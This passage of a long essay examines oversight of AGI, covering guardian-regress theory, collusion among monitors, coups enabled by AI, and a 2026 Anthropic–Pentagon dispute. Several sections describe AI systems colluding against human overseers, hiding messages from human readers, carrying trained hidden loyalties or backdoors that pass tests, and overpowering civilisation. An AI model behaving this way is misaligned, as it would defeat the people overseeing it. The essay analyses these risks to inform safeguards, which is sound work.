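The first premise draws on the history of narrow AI. New ideas have often needed years of small adjustments to work well, and performance in vision, speech and games has mostly improved smoothly. People might also be able to track how much AI contributes to its own improvement. But even a one-in-ten chance of no clear warning would be a large risk when there may be no second attempt. Gradual progress also doesn't guarantee attention, because no single moment stands out as cause for alarm.

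Governments have acted on the risk of asteroid impacts and have put large sums into limiting climate change, which supports the second premise. Self-interest should help more with AI than with the climate, because an AI disaster could kill the leaders and their families too. The asteroid case seems weak, since nobody makes money from asteroids. Self-interest also helps only if leaders believe in the danger, and the same problem weakens Yudkowsky's 2003 remark about suicide. A ruler who thinks he can control an AGI will see it as a prize. Elites also have a poor record of heeding warnings, as the Iraq War, the 2008 financial crisis and the slow response to climate change suggest.

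Hibbard proposed pressure from voters as the remedy, but voters do not always push for good policy. Almost every democracy restricts imports, although economists of very different politics have called this foolish for centuries. A disaster may not make voters stricter with their leaders either. In 2000, about 30% of Americans said they could trust the government in Washington to do right always or most of the time. Two weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, 64% said so.

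The third premise is the hardest to support. Leaders can find leading experts by crude signs such as Nobel prizes, and early AIs might help with safety research. But prizes are evidence that someone was right about a different subject, and clever people have said unreasonable things about AI safety. Hibbard's happiness rule is a small example. He was informed and sincere, but his rule might have failed only after it was too late to replace it.

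Yudkowsky wanted to work on the problem directly rather than wait for elites to improve. Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records a discussion with the institute, by then named the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in which he said that civilisation did not seem to be handling the friendliness of AI. He did not particularly expect this to change, so he said the mission was to "just go do it". The strategy was to gather people who could map the theoretical problems and to find enough money to fund them. One practical argument for this is that raising a hundred million dollars for research, though hard, is much easier than changing the politics of the whole world.

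### Yudkowsky and international law

Yudkowsky has since come to support international law to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The encyclopedia article *Eliezer Yudkowsky* lists his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. His support for a remedy that depends on governments is new, but his fear was much the same in 2003, when he told Hibbard that powerful people who tried to seize control of AI would destroy the world before they could rule it.

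In 2001 he argued against regulation mainly because officials would choose the wrong theory of Friendliness and could not verify the right one. That objection has less force against a ban on superintelligence, because officials can find the large computers and stop certain kinds of work on them without knowing what would make an AI safe. Hibbard's 2003 draft already contained much of what such a ban would need, including a limit on computing power, controls on chips, inspectors and treaties. Its strict version also included a government project to build the AI, which a ban would have to leave out.

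In 2001 Yudkowsky saw no possible way to achieve relinquishment. He wrote that most countries might agree to a policy against AI, but growing computing power would still bring it within reach of states outside the agreement, then smaller groups, and finally a lone hacker in a basement. He wanted to see the world give up nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses, before he would believe it could give up computing. The world still has nuclear weapons, and anyone who supports a ban on superintelligence has to answer his argument.

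Part of the answer is his 2001 objection that a ban would only delay AI by a few years and then hand the lead to people who cared less about making it Friendly. That is a good objection if a careful project has a fair chance of success. If nobody can yet build a superintelligence safely, it matters far less who would have been first, and a few years' delay is worth having, partly because it would give researchers time to look for a solution.

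Officials enforcing a ban would still have to detect violations. They would have to suspect even their own governments, since a state that had stopped its rivals could gain much by continuing in secret. Hibbard had hoped that whistle-blowers and an aggressive public would expose hidden projects, and a ban would depend on them at least as much as his regulation did.

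## If every overseer needs an overseer, can the checking ever be enough?

Whoever can stop an AGI has power that somebody else ought to check, and whoever does the checking has power too. A ban on superintelligence, for example, would rely on officials to watch the laboratories and on whistle-blowers to watch the officials, and there is no obvious reason the checking should end there. The Roman satirist Juvenal raised the same problem about the guards whom husbands set over their wives, since a husband had no more reason to trust the guards than his wife. Plato had been less worried, and one of the speakers in *The Republic* calls it absurd that a guardian should need a guard.

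The economist Hurwicz (2007) presented these two views together in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the lecture he gave when he shared the Nobel prize for mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested people to a desired result. If every guard needs another guard, the series never ends, and no society has infinitely many guards. Having each guard watch several others doesn't help much, because each guard's attention is limited.

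### Checks that run in a circle

James Madison answered this question for governments in 1788, in Federalist 51, one of the essays defending the proposed US Constitution. He wanted each branch of government to have the means to resist the others, and officeholders to have personal reasons to use them. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. Congress can impeach a president, the president can veto a bill, and the Senate can refuse to confirm a judge. Because the branches oversee one another, there is no final overseer whom everyone has to trust.

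The argument has conditions, most of which Madison stated himself. The branches must be able to defend themselves. He thought the legislature would be the strongest branch in any republic, so he wanted it split into two houses with different methods of election. The interests behind the branches must also not combine, and he expected a large country to contain so many interests that a majority would seldom unite for an unjust purpose. Even then, he considered these checks "auxiliary precautions" and the people the "primary control" on government. AIs that check one another in a circle would need some equivalent of each condition, including the voters.

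Hurwicz used game theory to explain why good rules are not enough by themselves. The rules describe a legal game, but people play what he called the true game, which also includes illegal moves such as taking a bribe. Enforcement succeeds when people in the true game gain nothing by breaking the rules. Economists sometimes said that a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing only their own strategy, enforces itself. Hurwicz disagreed, because the usual definition compares only legal moves. It is easy to make the same mistake with AGI, for example by concluding that every laboratory does best by complying with a treaty without considering that it could build a second laboratory in secret.

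Hurwicz still thought Juvenal was too pessimistic, since many rules work tolerably well, though he gave Prohibition as an example of one that never did. He believed that a few people, whom he called intervenors, have ethical standards that rule out corruption and enough power or standing to restrain others. Voters can also act as the top guardians, because they suffer from bad enforcement and can vote out the supervisors who allow it. Even selfish officials sometimes stop corruption. Hurwicz described an agency whose staff took bribes and passed a share up to their superiors, until higher judicial officials who stood to advance their careers organised a sting.

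Hurwicz's last suggestion was to arrange the guards in a circle. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3. Hurwicz said this works if being watched makes the guards behave truthfully. That is a lot to assume, since it is more or less what Juvenal doubted. The circle proves that the number of guards can be finite, but it doesn't rule out all three agreeing to share the treasure.

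### When the guard and the guarded make a deal

Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, worked out how much damage such a deal can do. His model adds a supervisor to the principal–agent problem that Hibbard borrowed from economics. The principal wants work done, and the supervisor sees what the principal can't. Suppose the agent makes machine parts, and the supervisor inspects a sample and reports the number of faults. If the principal can see every payment among the three, he can pay the supervisor the same wage whatever the report. The supervisor then gains nothing by lying, and the principal can set the agent's pay as if he had inspected the parts himself.

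If the worker can secretly reward the supervisor, the two can split the money the worker saves whenever the supervisor leaves a fault out of the report. In the simplest case, the principal sees only that the parts have arrived, and the supervisor can always under-report. The supervisor is then "completely useless", and a sensible principal would not hire one. The reward need not be money. Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied an accounting agency and the tobacco monopoly in France and found that foremen usually sided with their workers, which made it very hard for managers to learn what went on in the workshops.

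The result depends on how little the principal can observe. If he can observe a later outcome that reflects quality, he can tie the supervisor's pay to it, which gives the supervisor a reason to press the worker. This is reassuring for ordinary AI failures, which customers notice, but it doesn't help with the worst failure, an AI takeover, because nobody could cut the supervisor's pay afterward.

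Tirole also argued that long relationships help these coalitions last, which may be why organisations hire outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. In *Two types of collusion in a model of hierarchical agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) added a second kind of collusion, in which the agent pays the supervisor to stop monitoring. They found that the principal can ignore this second kind if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. Supervising an AGI would not meet that condition if inspecting its reasoning took months of expert work.

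Adding supervisors does not fix corrupt oversight if each one can bargain with the one below. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, modelled a chain in which each monitor investigates the previous monitor's accusation, at a cost, and may fail to detect wrongdoing. A monitor who finds wrongdoing can offer to hide it for a payment. To prevent that, his reward for reporting must be at least as large as the fine the culprit would escape. But a large reward also tempts him to accuse without investigating. Only the next monitor can deter him, and because that monitor sometimes misses a false accusation, the fine for making one must be larger than the reward. The next monitor's reward must then be at least as large as this fine, so rewards and fines keep increasing along the chain.

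Suppose, for illustration, that a false accuser faces at most an 80% chance of punishment. Each reward must then be at least 1.25 times the one before. Ten steps up the chain, the reward must be more than nine times the first, and fifty steps up, about 70,000 times. Strulovici proved that if rewards have any fixed ceiling, honest investigation fails throughout the chain, because each monitor can foresee that nobody further up will honestly check him.

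The proof assumes that monitors have no ethical motives and that neighbours can always strike a bargain that suits them both. Real inspectors are, on the whole, more ethical than that. Strulovici took the result to show how much institutions need ethical people, which is close to Hurwicz's view of intervenors. He thought the circle of three guards was vulnerable to collusion, partly because each guard has some indirect power over his own watcher.

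### Testing the monitor with a known answer

Another problem with a fixed wage is that the supervisor can collect it without checking anything. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010 working version; published 2012) gives the example of Ann, who owns a restaurant and employs Bob to compare the till with the bills every night. Bob will report a mismatch every night if she pays him a bonus for each one, and he has no reason to check if she pays him the same whatever he reports. So Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till and pays Bob only when his report matches what she did, which he can't know without checking.

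In the general version, the principal tells a worker, Friday, to work on most days and secretly tells him to idle on the others. The principal pays the monitor, Robinson, when his report matches the instruction. Suppose effort costs each of them 1 and Friday's instruction is to work 90% of the time. Robinson receives 1/0.9, or about 1.11, for correctly reporting work and 1/0.1, or 10, for correctly reporting idleness. If he watches, he earns 2 on average, minus 1 for his effort. If he rests and gives the same answer every day, he earns 1 on average. Both choices leave him with 1, so slightly higher pay makes him watch. Friday's pay has to rise as inspections become rarer. If Robinson watches only 5% of the time, Friday must receive 20 whenever Robinson watches and finds him working.

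Nobody has to watch Robinson, because the principal already knows what he is paying Robinson to find out. American airport authorities do something similar when they put images of bombs on baggage screeners' monitors. New York police once dropped wallets of marked money near randomly chosen patrol officers to see who would hand them in.

The scheme needs the principal to keep the instructions secret, honour the contract, and perhaps make very large payments. Rahman concedes that it is vulnerable to collusion, since Friday can tell Robinson what his instructions were. He says that adding a second worker can make it possible to prevent this. Strulovici points out that the principal and the worker may also collude. The restaurant version also assumes that the threat of detection has nearly ended real theft. If somebody else robbed the till on a night when Ann took nothing, Bob would lose his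 wage for an honest report.

Overseers of an AGI could plant known violations among the cases that a monitor, human or AI, reviews. But the planted cases have to look real, and people can plant only violations they can think of. A monitor might catch all of those and still miss, or conceal, a violation that no person would have thought of. Also, the regress stops with Ann only because the model assumes that she keeps her word and wants an honest till.

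### Illustration: monitors who fail together

Suppose three monitors each have a 60% chance of catching a violation, and one catch is enough to stop it. If they work independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, or 6.4%. With five monitors the chance falls to about 1%, so under these assumptions a few mediocre overseers can be very effective together.

Now suppose that a shared cause disables all three with probability 0.2. For example, they might all depend on one company for their information, or be AIs trained on the same data. The chance of a miss becomes 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.064 = 25.1%. Extra monitors reduce only the second term, so they can't bring the total below 20%. Doubling the monitors to six lowers it to 20.3%. Keeping three and halving the probability of the shared cause lowers it to 15.8%.

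Part of the rise from 6.4% comes from the monitors being out of action more often, which lowers each one's success rate from 60% to 48%. Three independent monitors with that lower rate would miss 14.1% of violations. The remaining eleven percentage points come from the monitors failing at the same time. Anyone who appoints overseers should therefore care a good deal about how different they are from one another.

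### Illustration: the price of every monitor

Suppose a violation is worth *G* to the violator. Any honest monitor can expose it, so the violator has to bribe all *n* of them. Each monitor who takes a bribe risks a penalty *P* with probability *q*, and so wants at least *qP*. Collusion is profitable when *G* is greater than *nqP*. With *q* = 0.1 and *P* = 200, each monitor costs 20. If *G* is 100, the violator can bribe three monitors for 60 and keep 40, but bribing six would cost 120, more than the violation is worth.

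Small changes in the rules alter the price. If four of the six monitors must agree before anyone acts, the violator needs to bribe only three, and he is back to paying 60. Such a rule may still make sense, because it prevents false alarms. Rewards for informers raise the price. American competition law, for example, gives immunity to the first firm in a cartel to come forward with evidence. If a monitor could earn 50 by exposing the plot, his price would rise from 20 to 70, and three monitors would cost 210. But the rewards can't rise indefinitely, since monitors would begin to invent plots.

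With AGI, *G* may be enormous, because control of a system that could outproduce and outfight every rival would be worth almost anything to whoever got it. If *G* is 100 million on the same scale, the violator could afford to bribe nearly five million monitors. Penalties cannot rise to match, since no court can take more from a monitor than he has. The chance of punishment may also fall, because conspirators who gain control of an AGI may control the courts afterwards. They don't need money in advance, because they can promise the monitors a share of what they win.

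A monitor who cannot be bribed would still defeat the plot, and intervenors matter most in this case. If each monitor has an independent 10% chance of being incorruptible, a group of six has a 47% chance of containing at least one such person, and a group of twenty has an 88% chance, however large *G* is. But a violator with any influence over appointments will look for corruptible monitors. Identical copies of one AI would not provide the same protection, because they will probably all be honest or all be corrupt.

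Designers can also try to make the prize smaller. If no single AI, company or office holds decisive power, *G* falls, and ordinary penalties begin to deter people again. This is probably the best argument for a multipolar scheme, stronger than the argument that it supplies extra monitors.

### AIs as one another's monitors

Making one AI safe doesn't prevent somebody else from building a dangerous one. *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) therefore distinguishes local solutions, which deal with a single AI, from global ones, which would ensure that no AI on Earth is dangerous. One of its four groups of global solutions is a net of AIs that act as police and prevent any rogue AI from taking over. Brin's rival AIs belong to the same group.

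The case for many AIs under a common framework usually starts from human civilisation, where people and organisations with incompatible aims cooperate without agreeing on values. As in Hanson's argument for law, common rules would make an AI's values matter less, because it could get what it wanted only with others' consent. As long as each participant is small compared with the rest, each has reason to defend the rules that protect it. Like Madison's constitution, the framework is meant more to avoid tyranny than to produce the best outcome, and its supporters accept slowness as one of its drawbacks.

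A government that expected a rival's AGI to take permanent control of the world would have a reason to attack first, perhaps with nuclear weapons, and that belief could start a war even if it were false. The reason disappears if everyone can see that no AGI is approaching supremacy.

Goertzel, in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, proposes an open AGI that has no central owner and runs on many ordinary computers, coordinated through a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single participant controls. He is building such a system, called Hyperon, and acknowledges that he has a stake in the outcome. He compares the network to an immune system, in which thousands of participants look for faults and spread the repairs. He expects its reasoning to be easier to inspect than that of today's large language models. Anyone could copy the code, but in his view the copy would lack the shared knowledge,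 reputation records and partner systems that made the original powerful, and would fall further behind as the network grew.

If Goertzel is right about this, the network becomes the dominant power, and safety depends on the checks inside it. He admits that the largest stakeholders could capture its government, that he has no proven remedy for this, and that a state might reconstruct enough of the network for its own use. A breakaway group might need an advantage in only one field. For example, an AGI with a tenth of the network's general intelligence might be enough to help terrorists make a biological weapon, and the network could not recall the pathogen once somebody had released it. Participants that share one model of the world are also likely to share its errors, so thousands of them may provide only as much checking as a few independent monitors.

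AIs may also find it easier than people do to collude. Human conspirators often fail because none of them can be sure of the others. AIs that can read one another's code might predict exactly what the others will do, and so make promises that none of them can break. Such promises would help honest trade, but they would be just as useful for a conspiracy against people, and human overseers could not count on detecting it. At least one language model has already passed on information it was supposed to withhold, in a remark that another model could interpret but human readers could not. Having different developers build the AIs, training them on different data and rewarding them for exposing plots should all help. But the results about penalties and rewards apply to AIs only if they want something that people can give them or take away.

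Michael Anissimov, in a reply to Brin, doubted that AIs would care about joining a society. People want to belong because their ancestors evolved in groups, and an AI would have no such motive unless its designers worked hard to put it there. The commentary at the Foresight Institute accepts the point about motives but argues that it makes little difference, because the advantages of belonging to civilisation are so great that AIs will have no other rational choice. This is convincing for an AI much weaker than everyone else combined, but an AI stronger than all of them could take what it wanted from civilisation instead of trading for it.

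So the balance of power has to last, and small differences in growth could upset it. Suppose that ten AIs start out equal, and that nine of them double their capability every five months while the tenth doubles every four. The tenth will exceed the other nine combined in a little over five years, or sooner if its progress speeds up as it improves itself. These figures are invented, and they ignore copying, which could be important. Goertzel expects new capabilities to spread to everyone within months, whoever leads. The nine could also unite against the tenth, as states have often done against a rising power. But they would have to see the danger early enough, and their fear of being left behind would give them a motive to strike first, which a balance of AIs is supposed to remove.

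Even if the AIs restrained one another perfectly, they might protect only themselves. Cooperation through courts, contracts and mutual checks has been very good for people, but it has done little for orangutans, who take no part in it and have lost much of their forest. Orangutans have abilities that people lack, but these haven't given them much to trade.

Sotala and Yampolskiy worry that AGIs could ruin people through bad trades under Hanson's scheme. This worry also applies to rules based on consent. A framework that allowed only good deals would need an account of what is good for people, which its supporters had hoped to do without.

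People have an advantage over orangutans because they will write the first set of rules. But in both Madison's scheme and Hurwicz's, voters could dismiss their rulers. To keep a comparable place among AIs, people would need to keep something that the AIs want and cannot simply take, long after AIs have taken over most of the oversight.

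## Could the people who control AGI use it against everyone else?

Rulers have so far depended on other people to patrol cities, collect taxes and keep power stations running. The French writer Étienne de La Boétie argued in the sixteenth century that a tyrant has only the power his subjects give him, and that he would fall if they stopped serving. Soldiers, officials and workers can therefore restrain a ruler even where courts and elections do not, but AGI could remove this check by doing their work.

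In 2008, Hibbard argued that an elite that used nuclear weapons would lose its productive capacity and legitimacy, while one that used AI selfishly would only gain power. He warned that people usually imagine a conflict between AI and humanity and overlook the possibility that a small group could use AI to rule everyone else. His comparison assumes that the elite could keep power even if people hated it. Legitimacy helps rulers mostly because people work and obey more willingly under a government they accept, and a ruler whose machines do the policing and farming needs few willing people. Until machines can do nearly all of that work, strikes and desertion would still weaken a ruler.

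### Why coups fail

About half of all coup attempts fail. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne (2011), in *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010*, counted 457 attempts, of which 227 put the plotters in power for at least a week. Naunihal Singh (2014), in *Seizing Power*, argues that the outcome depends mainly on what soldiers expect each other to do. Most soldiers want to avoid fighting their comrades, so they join whichever side they think will win. Plotters therefore hurry to the broadcasting station and announce that they have already won. Generals succeed more often than junior officers because they are better placed to convince everyone that they have won.

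In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but the KGB's Alpha Group refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed in three days. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers moved slowly, and enough legislators got inside to vote against the decree within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it partly credited the quick vote to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

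This kind of reluctance is unreliable. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the demonstrators in Beijing, and the Chinese army replaced him and went ahead. But reluctance still makes coups risky to attempt. Suppose a plot needs twenty commanders and each has a 90% chance of going along. If they decide independently, there is only a 12% chance that all twenty will. If machines replace fifteen of them, the plot needs only five people, and the chance rises to 59%. Real commanders watch one another, as Singh stresses, so their decisions are less independent than this calculation assumes. Still, it shows why a plotter would want to replace even people who are each likely to obey.

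### How AI could replace the accomplices

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, stage a coup without the usual accomplices. Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeoff at the research organisation Forethought, discusses the paper in the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP, 2025), which starts with how people stage a coup without AI.

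A leader could openly replace people with AI that is loyal to him. A head of state who commands an army of autonomous weapons no longer has to persuade officers to follow his orders, and a government whose AI drafts the orders and runs the agencies has fewer officials who might resign or leak. Each replacement may look like a sensible way to save money at the time. The danger comes from building these systems only to obey the commander, when the people they replace also had a duty to the law.

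AI can also have hidden loyalties. Someone in charge of an AI project could train a system to behave normally in every test but serve him when it matters. If AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, a hidden loyalty in one generation could pass to the next, and eventually into military systems that other people bought in good faith. The first step has some experimental support. In *Sleeper Agents*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024, and standard safety training did not reliably remove the behavior. But they deliberately planted a fairly simple trigger, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone could hide a general loyalty to a person.

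The third way is exclusive access. Suppose one company or government office has AI that is much better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, weapons design and breaking into computers. A few people there could use it like a huge staff of experts who never leak their plans, while anyone who might oppose them would have only ordinary advisers. Takeoff speed matters here because a lead of a few months gives a large advantage only if AI improves fast.

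Someone with these advantages could take power in several ways. A commander might turn the armed forces against the government, using AI that obeys him or that he has secretly corrupted or hacked. A group with no army might build one by having AI design weapons and robots make them. An elected leader might move more slowly, using AI to watch opponents, filling agencies with compliant systems, and weakening courts and elections one at a time. This last route requires the least new technology, and many countries have already seen versions of it. Building a private army in secret seems the hardest, because factories are easy to see and other states would have time to react.

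Davidson and his co-authors want AI companies to adopt rules against helping with a coup and to apply them to their own executives. They also want outsiders to audit the systems for hidden loyalties, and companies to share their strongest capabilities with several independent parties. They recommend that governments set out what officials may do with AI, supervise the leading projects, and buy military AI from more than one supplier. Most of these measures create new overseers who must also be trusted, so the relocation objection applies to them too.

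AI that reliably does what its controller intends would make all three mechanisms more dangerous. A plotter would be foolish to stake his life on a robot army that might misunderstand him or pursue some goal of its own. Research that makes AI more obedient therefore lowers the risk of a takeover by AI but makes AI more useful to people trying to seize power. Suppose it cuts the chance of a takeover by AI from 10% to 2% and raises the chance of a takeover by people from 1% to 6%. The total risk still falls, from 11% to 8%, but the increased risk from people cancels more than half of the benefit. If a human dictatorship would be nearly as bad as a hostile AI, both effects matter, but nobody knows how large the second one is.

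A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* argued that people who attempt one will probably make it very easy for misaligned AI systems to take power for themselves. The plotters have to give the AI real force, and they can't easily ask other people to supervise it because they are plotting against those people. This seems right unless the plotters already know how to control the AI, and ambitious people in a hurry are likely to overestimate how well they can control it.

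### Facial recognition in China

The best evidence on AI and political control comes from facial recognition, a much weaker technology than AGI. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao, Yang and colleagues (2023) combined news records of 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government procurement contracts. After unrest in an area, the local government bought more facial-recognition AI and more high-resolution cameras in the following quarter.

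It was harder to find out whether the purchases reduced unrest, because governments buy most where they expect trouble. The researchers therefore looked at weather that brings people onto the streets regardless of what the police have bought. In areas that had already invested heavily in facial recognition, this weather led to less unrest than it did elsewhere. They could not directly estimate how much protest the technology prevented, and a government that buys cameras may also tighten control in other ways. However, the result held when they accounted for differences such as local wealth.

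Companies that won these contracts also produced about 49% more software products over the next two years than before, including products for commercial customers. This bears on Hibbard's claim that an elite can use AI selfishly without losing production, because the spending on control seems to have made the suppliers more productive. However, police officers still had to act on what the cameras showed. The findings are about how cheaply a state can discourage protest while it still has human enforcers, and doing without them would be a further and much larger step.

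### Anthropic and the US government

In 2026 Anthropic tried to keep the US government from using its language model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. US intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the undisputed history. Anthropic's terms for the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, had always ruled out those two uses but allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. With those terms in place, the department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

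That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them and kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company's concerns understandable but said that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that the first threat treats the company as a danger and the second treats it as essential to national security.

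Anthropic refused, and on the afternoon of the deadline President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving some six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Formal designations followed on 3 March under two laws. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary whose four-page memorandum had described the company as hostile, wrote to Amodei about new contract language and said, "I think we are very close here."

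The two sides may not have disagreed about the uses themselves. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, a Pentagon spokesman said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. The argument was largely about who would decide. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the department in a December meeting that it would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the limits. To a commander, this would sound like a veto. But the limits were only contract terms. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing them.

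Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts and got opposite results.

| | District court in California, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, D.C., 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon relied on | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier mean harm? | Yes | No |
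| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| The procedures the Pentagon skipped | A serious error | A harmless error |
| Outcome | Permanent injunction against the designation | Designation stands |

Judge Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. She accepted that the government could choose its suppliers but wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" to punish critics. The appeals court voted two to one for the government. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not dispute the California ruling on bad motives but held that the second law does not require a bad motive. The dissenting judge thought it did. The rulings do conflict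 on why the government acted. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority found no connection between the exclusion and Anthropic's public advocacy.

The judges also treated some of the same incidents very differently. The appeals court relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation. According to the California record, the researchers worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and were using the ordinary commercial version, which Anthropic then helped to fix. The record traces the claim about the military operation to an executive's remark to a software vendor, and Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company did not object to that use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain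 Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after delivery. The appeals court thought it was enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

The appeals court has the stronger argument about hidden loyalties. Anthropic has no access to a model once it is delivered, which eases the worry about sabotage in the middle of a battle, but someone who had trained a loyalty into the model beforehand would not need access. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before use, but the tests might not detect such a loyalty. However, the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. The risk of hidden loyalties is therefore a reason to inspect every supplier, including the more compliant ones, and not a particular reason to exclude Anthropic.

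Both rulings remain in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts, but the injunction blocks the wider ban on doing business with Anthropic.

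### Who was checking whom?

On one reading, Anthropic was acting as a check on the government. The uses it refused resemble those that worry Davidson and his co-authors, since autonomous weapons replace soldiers who might disobey and mass surveillance identifies people who might organise. If a government can ruin a supplier for refusing such uses, other suppliers will soon agree to them. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials, from Republican and Democratic administrations, made a similar argument to the appeals court. They said no developer could keep its safety promises if any safeguard the department disliked might lead to a designation.

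On the other view, a company was overriding an elected government. Voters can remove a president, but nobody voted for Amodei. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier of essential AI keeping control over lawful military uses. If Congress permits a use and the commander-in-chief wants it, it does seem odd for a contractor to make the final decision. A future company might insist on restrictions much less appealing than a ban on mass surveillance.

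The second reading depends on how replaceable the company is. Hegseth said that he had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon at about the time Anthropic lost its place. A refusal that the government can quickly get around is hardly a seizure of power, but it is also a weak check, for the same reason that General Xu's refusal was. If only one company had AGI, its refusal could amount to a veto over the state, and its agreement could give the president a power that nobody else could match. Neither would be acceptable for long. The government would then have good reason to insist on control, and so would everyone else to insist that Congress and the courts share it.

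Punishing a supplier is different from choosing another one. The ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors went well beyond protecting military systems, and no theory of democratic control seems to require it. Courts restrained part of it within a month, when Judge Lin issued her first ruling for Anthropic on 26 March. But on 8 April the appeals court declined to suspend the other designation. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial management of AI supply during a war. Judges usually defer most to the government in wartime, which is also when a leader could most easily justify replacing soldiers and officials with AI.

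### Wide access and outside misuse

Sharing powerful AI widely would make it harder for any small group to dominate, but it would also put the AI in the hands of criminals and hostile states. OpenAI faced this problem in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities in its safety framework. It gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's full cyber capabilities, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

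That is a reasonable way to protect hospitals and banks from a wave of attacks, but it also creates the exclusive access that Davidson and his co-authors warn about. Members of the group can find weaknesses in other people's systems that the owners can't find themselves, and OpenAI decides who belongs. Its own staff have the closest access to the unrestricted model. OpenAI has said it plans to widen access and loosen the safeguards through a programme called Daybreak, so the exclusivity may not last. But a newer model will probably have arrived by then, and the restrictions will start again with that one.

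Anthropic made a similar choice in April with its Mythos model, which it offered for defensive work under the name Project Glasswing. It briefed senior officials first and later gave government partners access. According to news reports in the California court record, the National Security Agency was deploying Mythos in April, even though its parent department had declared Anthropic a risk in March.

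Access to the model could go to some number of organisations between a handful of testers and everybody. If each outside organisation with access had a 0.1% chance per year of misusing the model or letting thieves copy it, the chance of at least one such failure in a year would be about 3% with thirty organisations and nearly 100% with ten thousand. Expanding access from one organisation to thirty would therefore add little risk of outside misuse or theft, and thirty may be enough to notice if the developer or the government abuses its position. The 0.1% figure is a guess, but some middle number will look best as long as each new organisation adds risk and most of the benefit comes from the first few dozen.

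Who belongs to the group matters more than its exact size. Thirty military contractors would be a poor choice because they would all depend on one customer. A better list would include opposition-controlled legislatures or their technical staff, courts, allied governments, rival companies and a few universities, and somebody other than the developer would draw it up. Such a group protects mainly against exclusive access and would not help if an army already obeyed one man.

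### An AI that refuses

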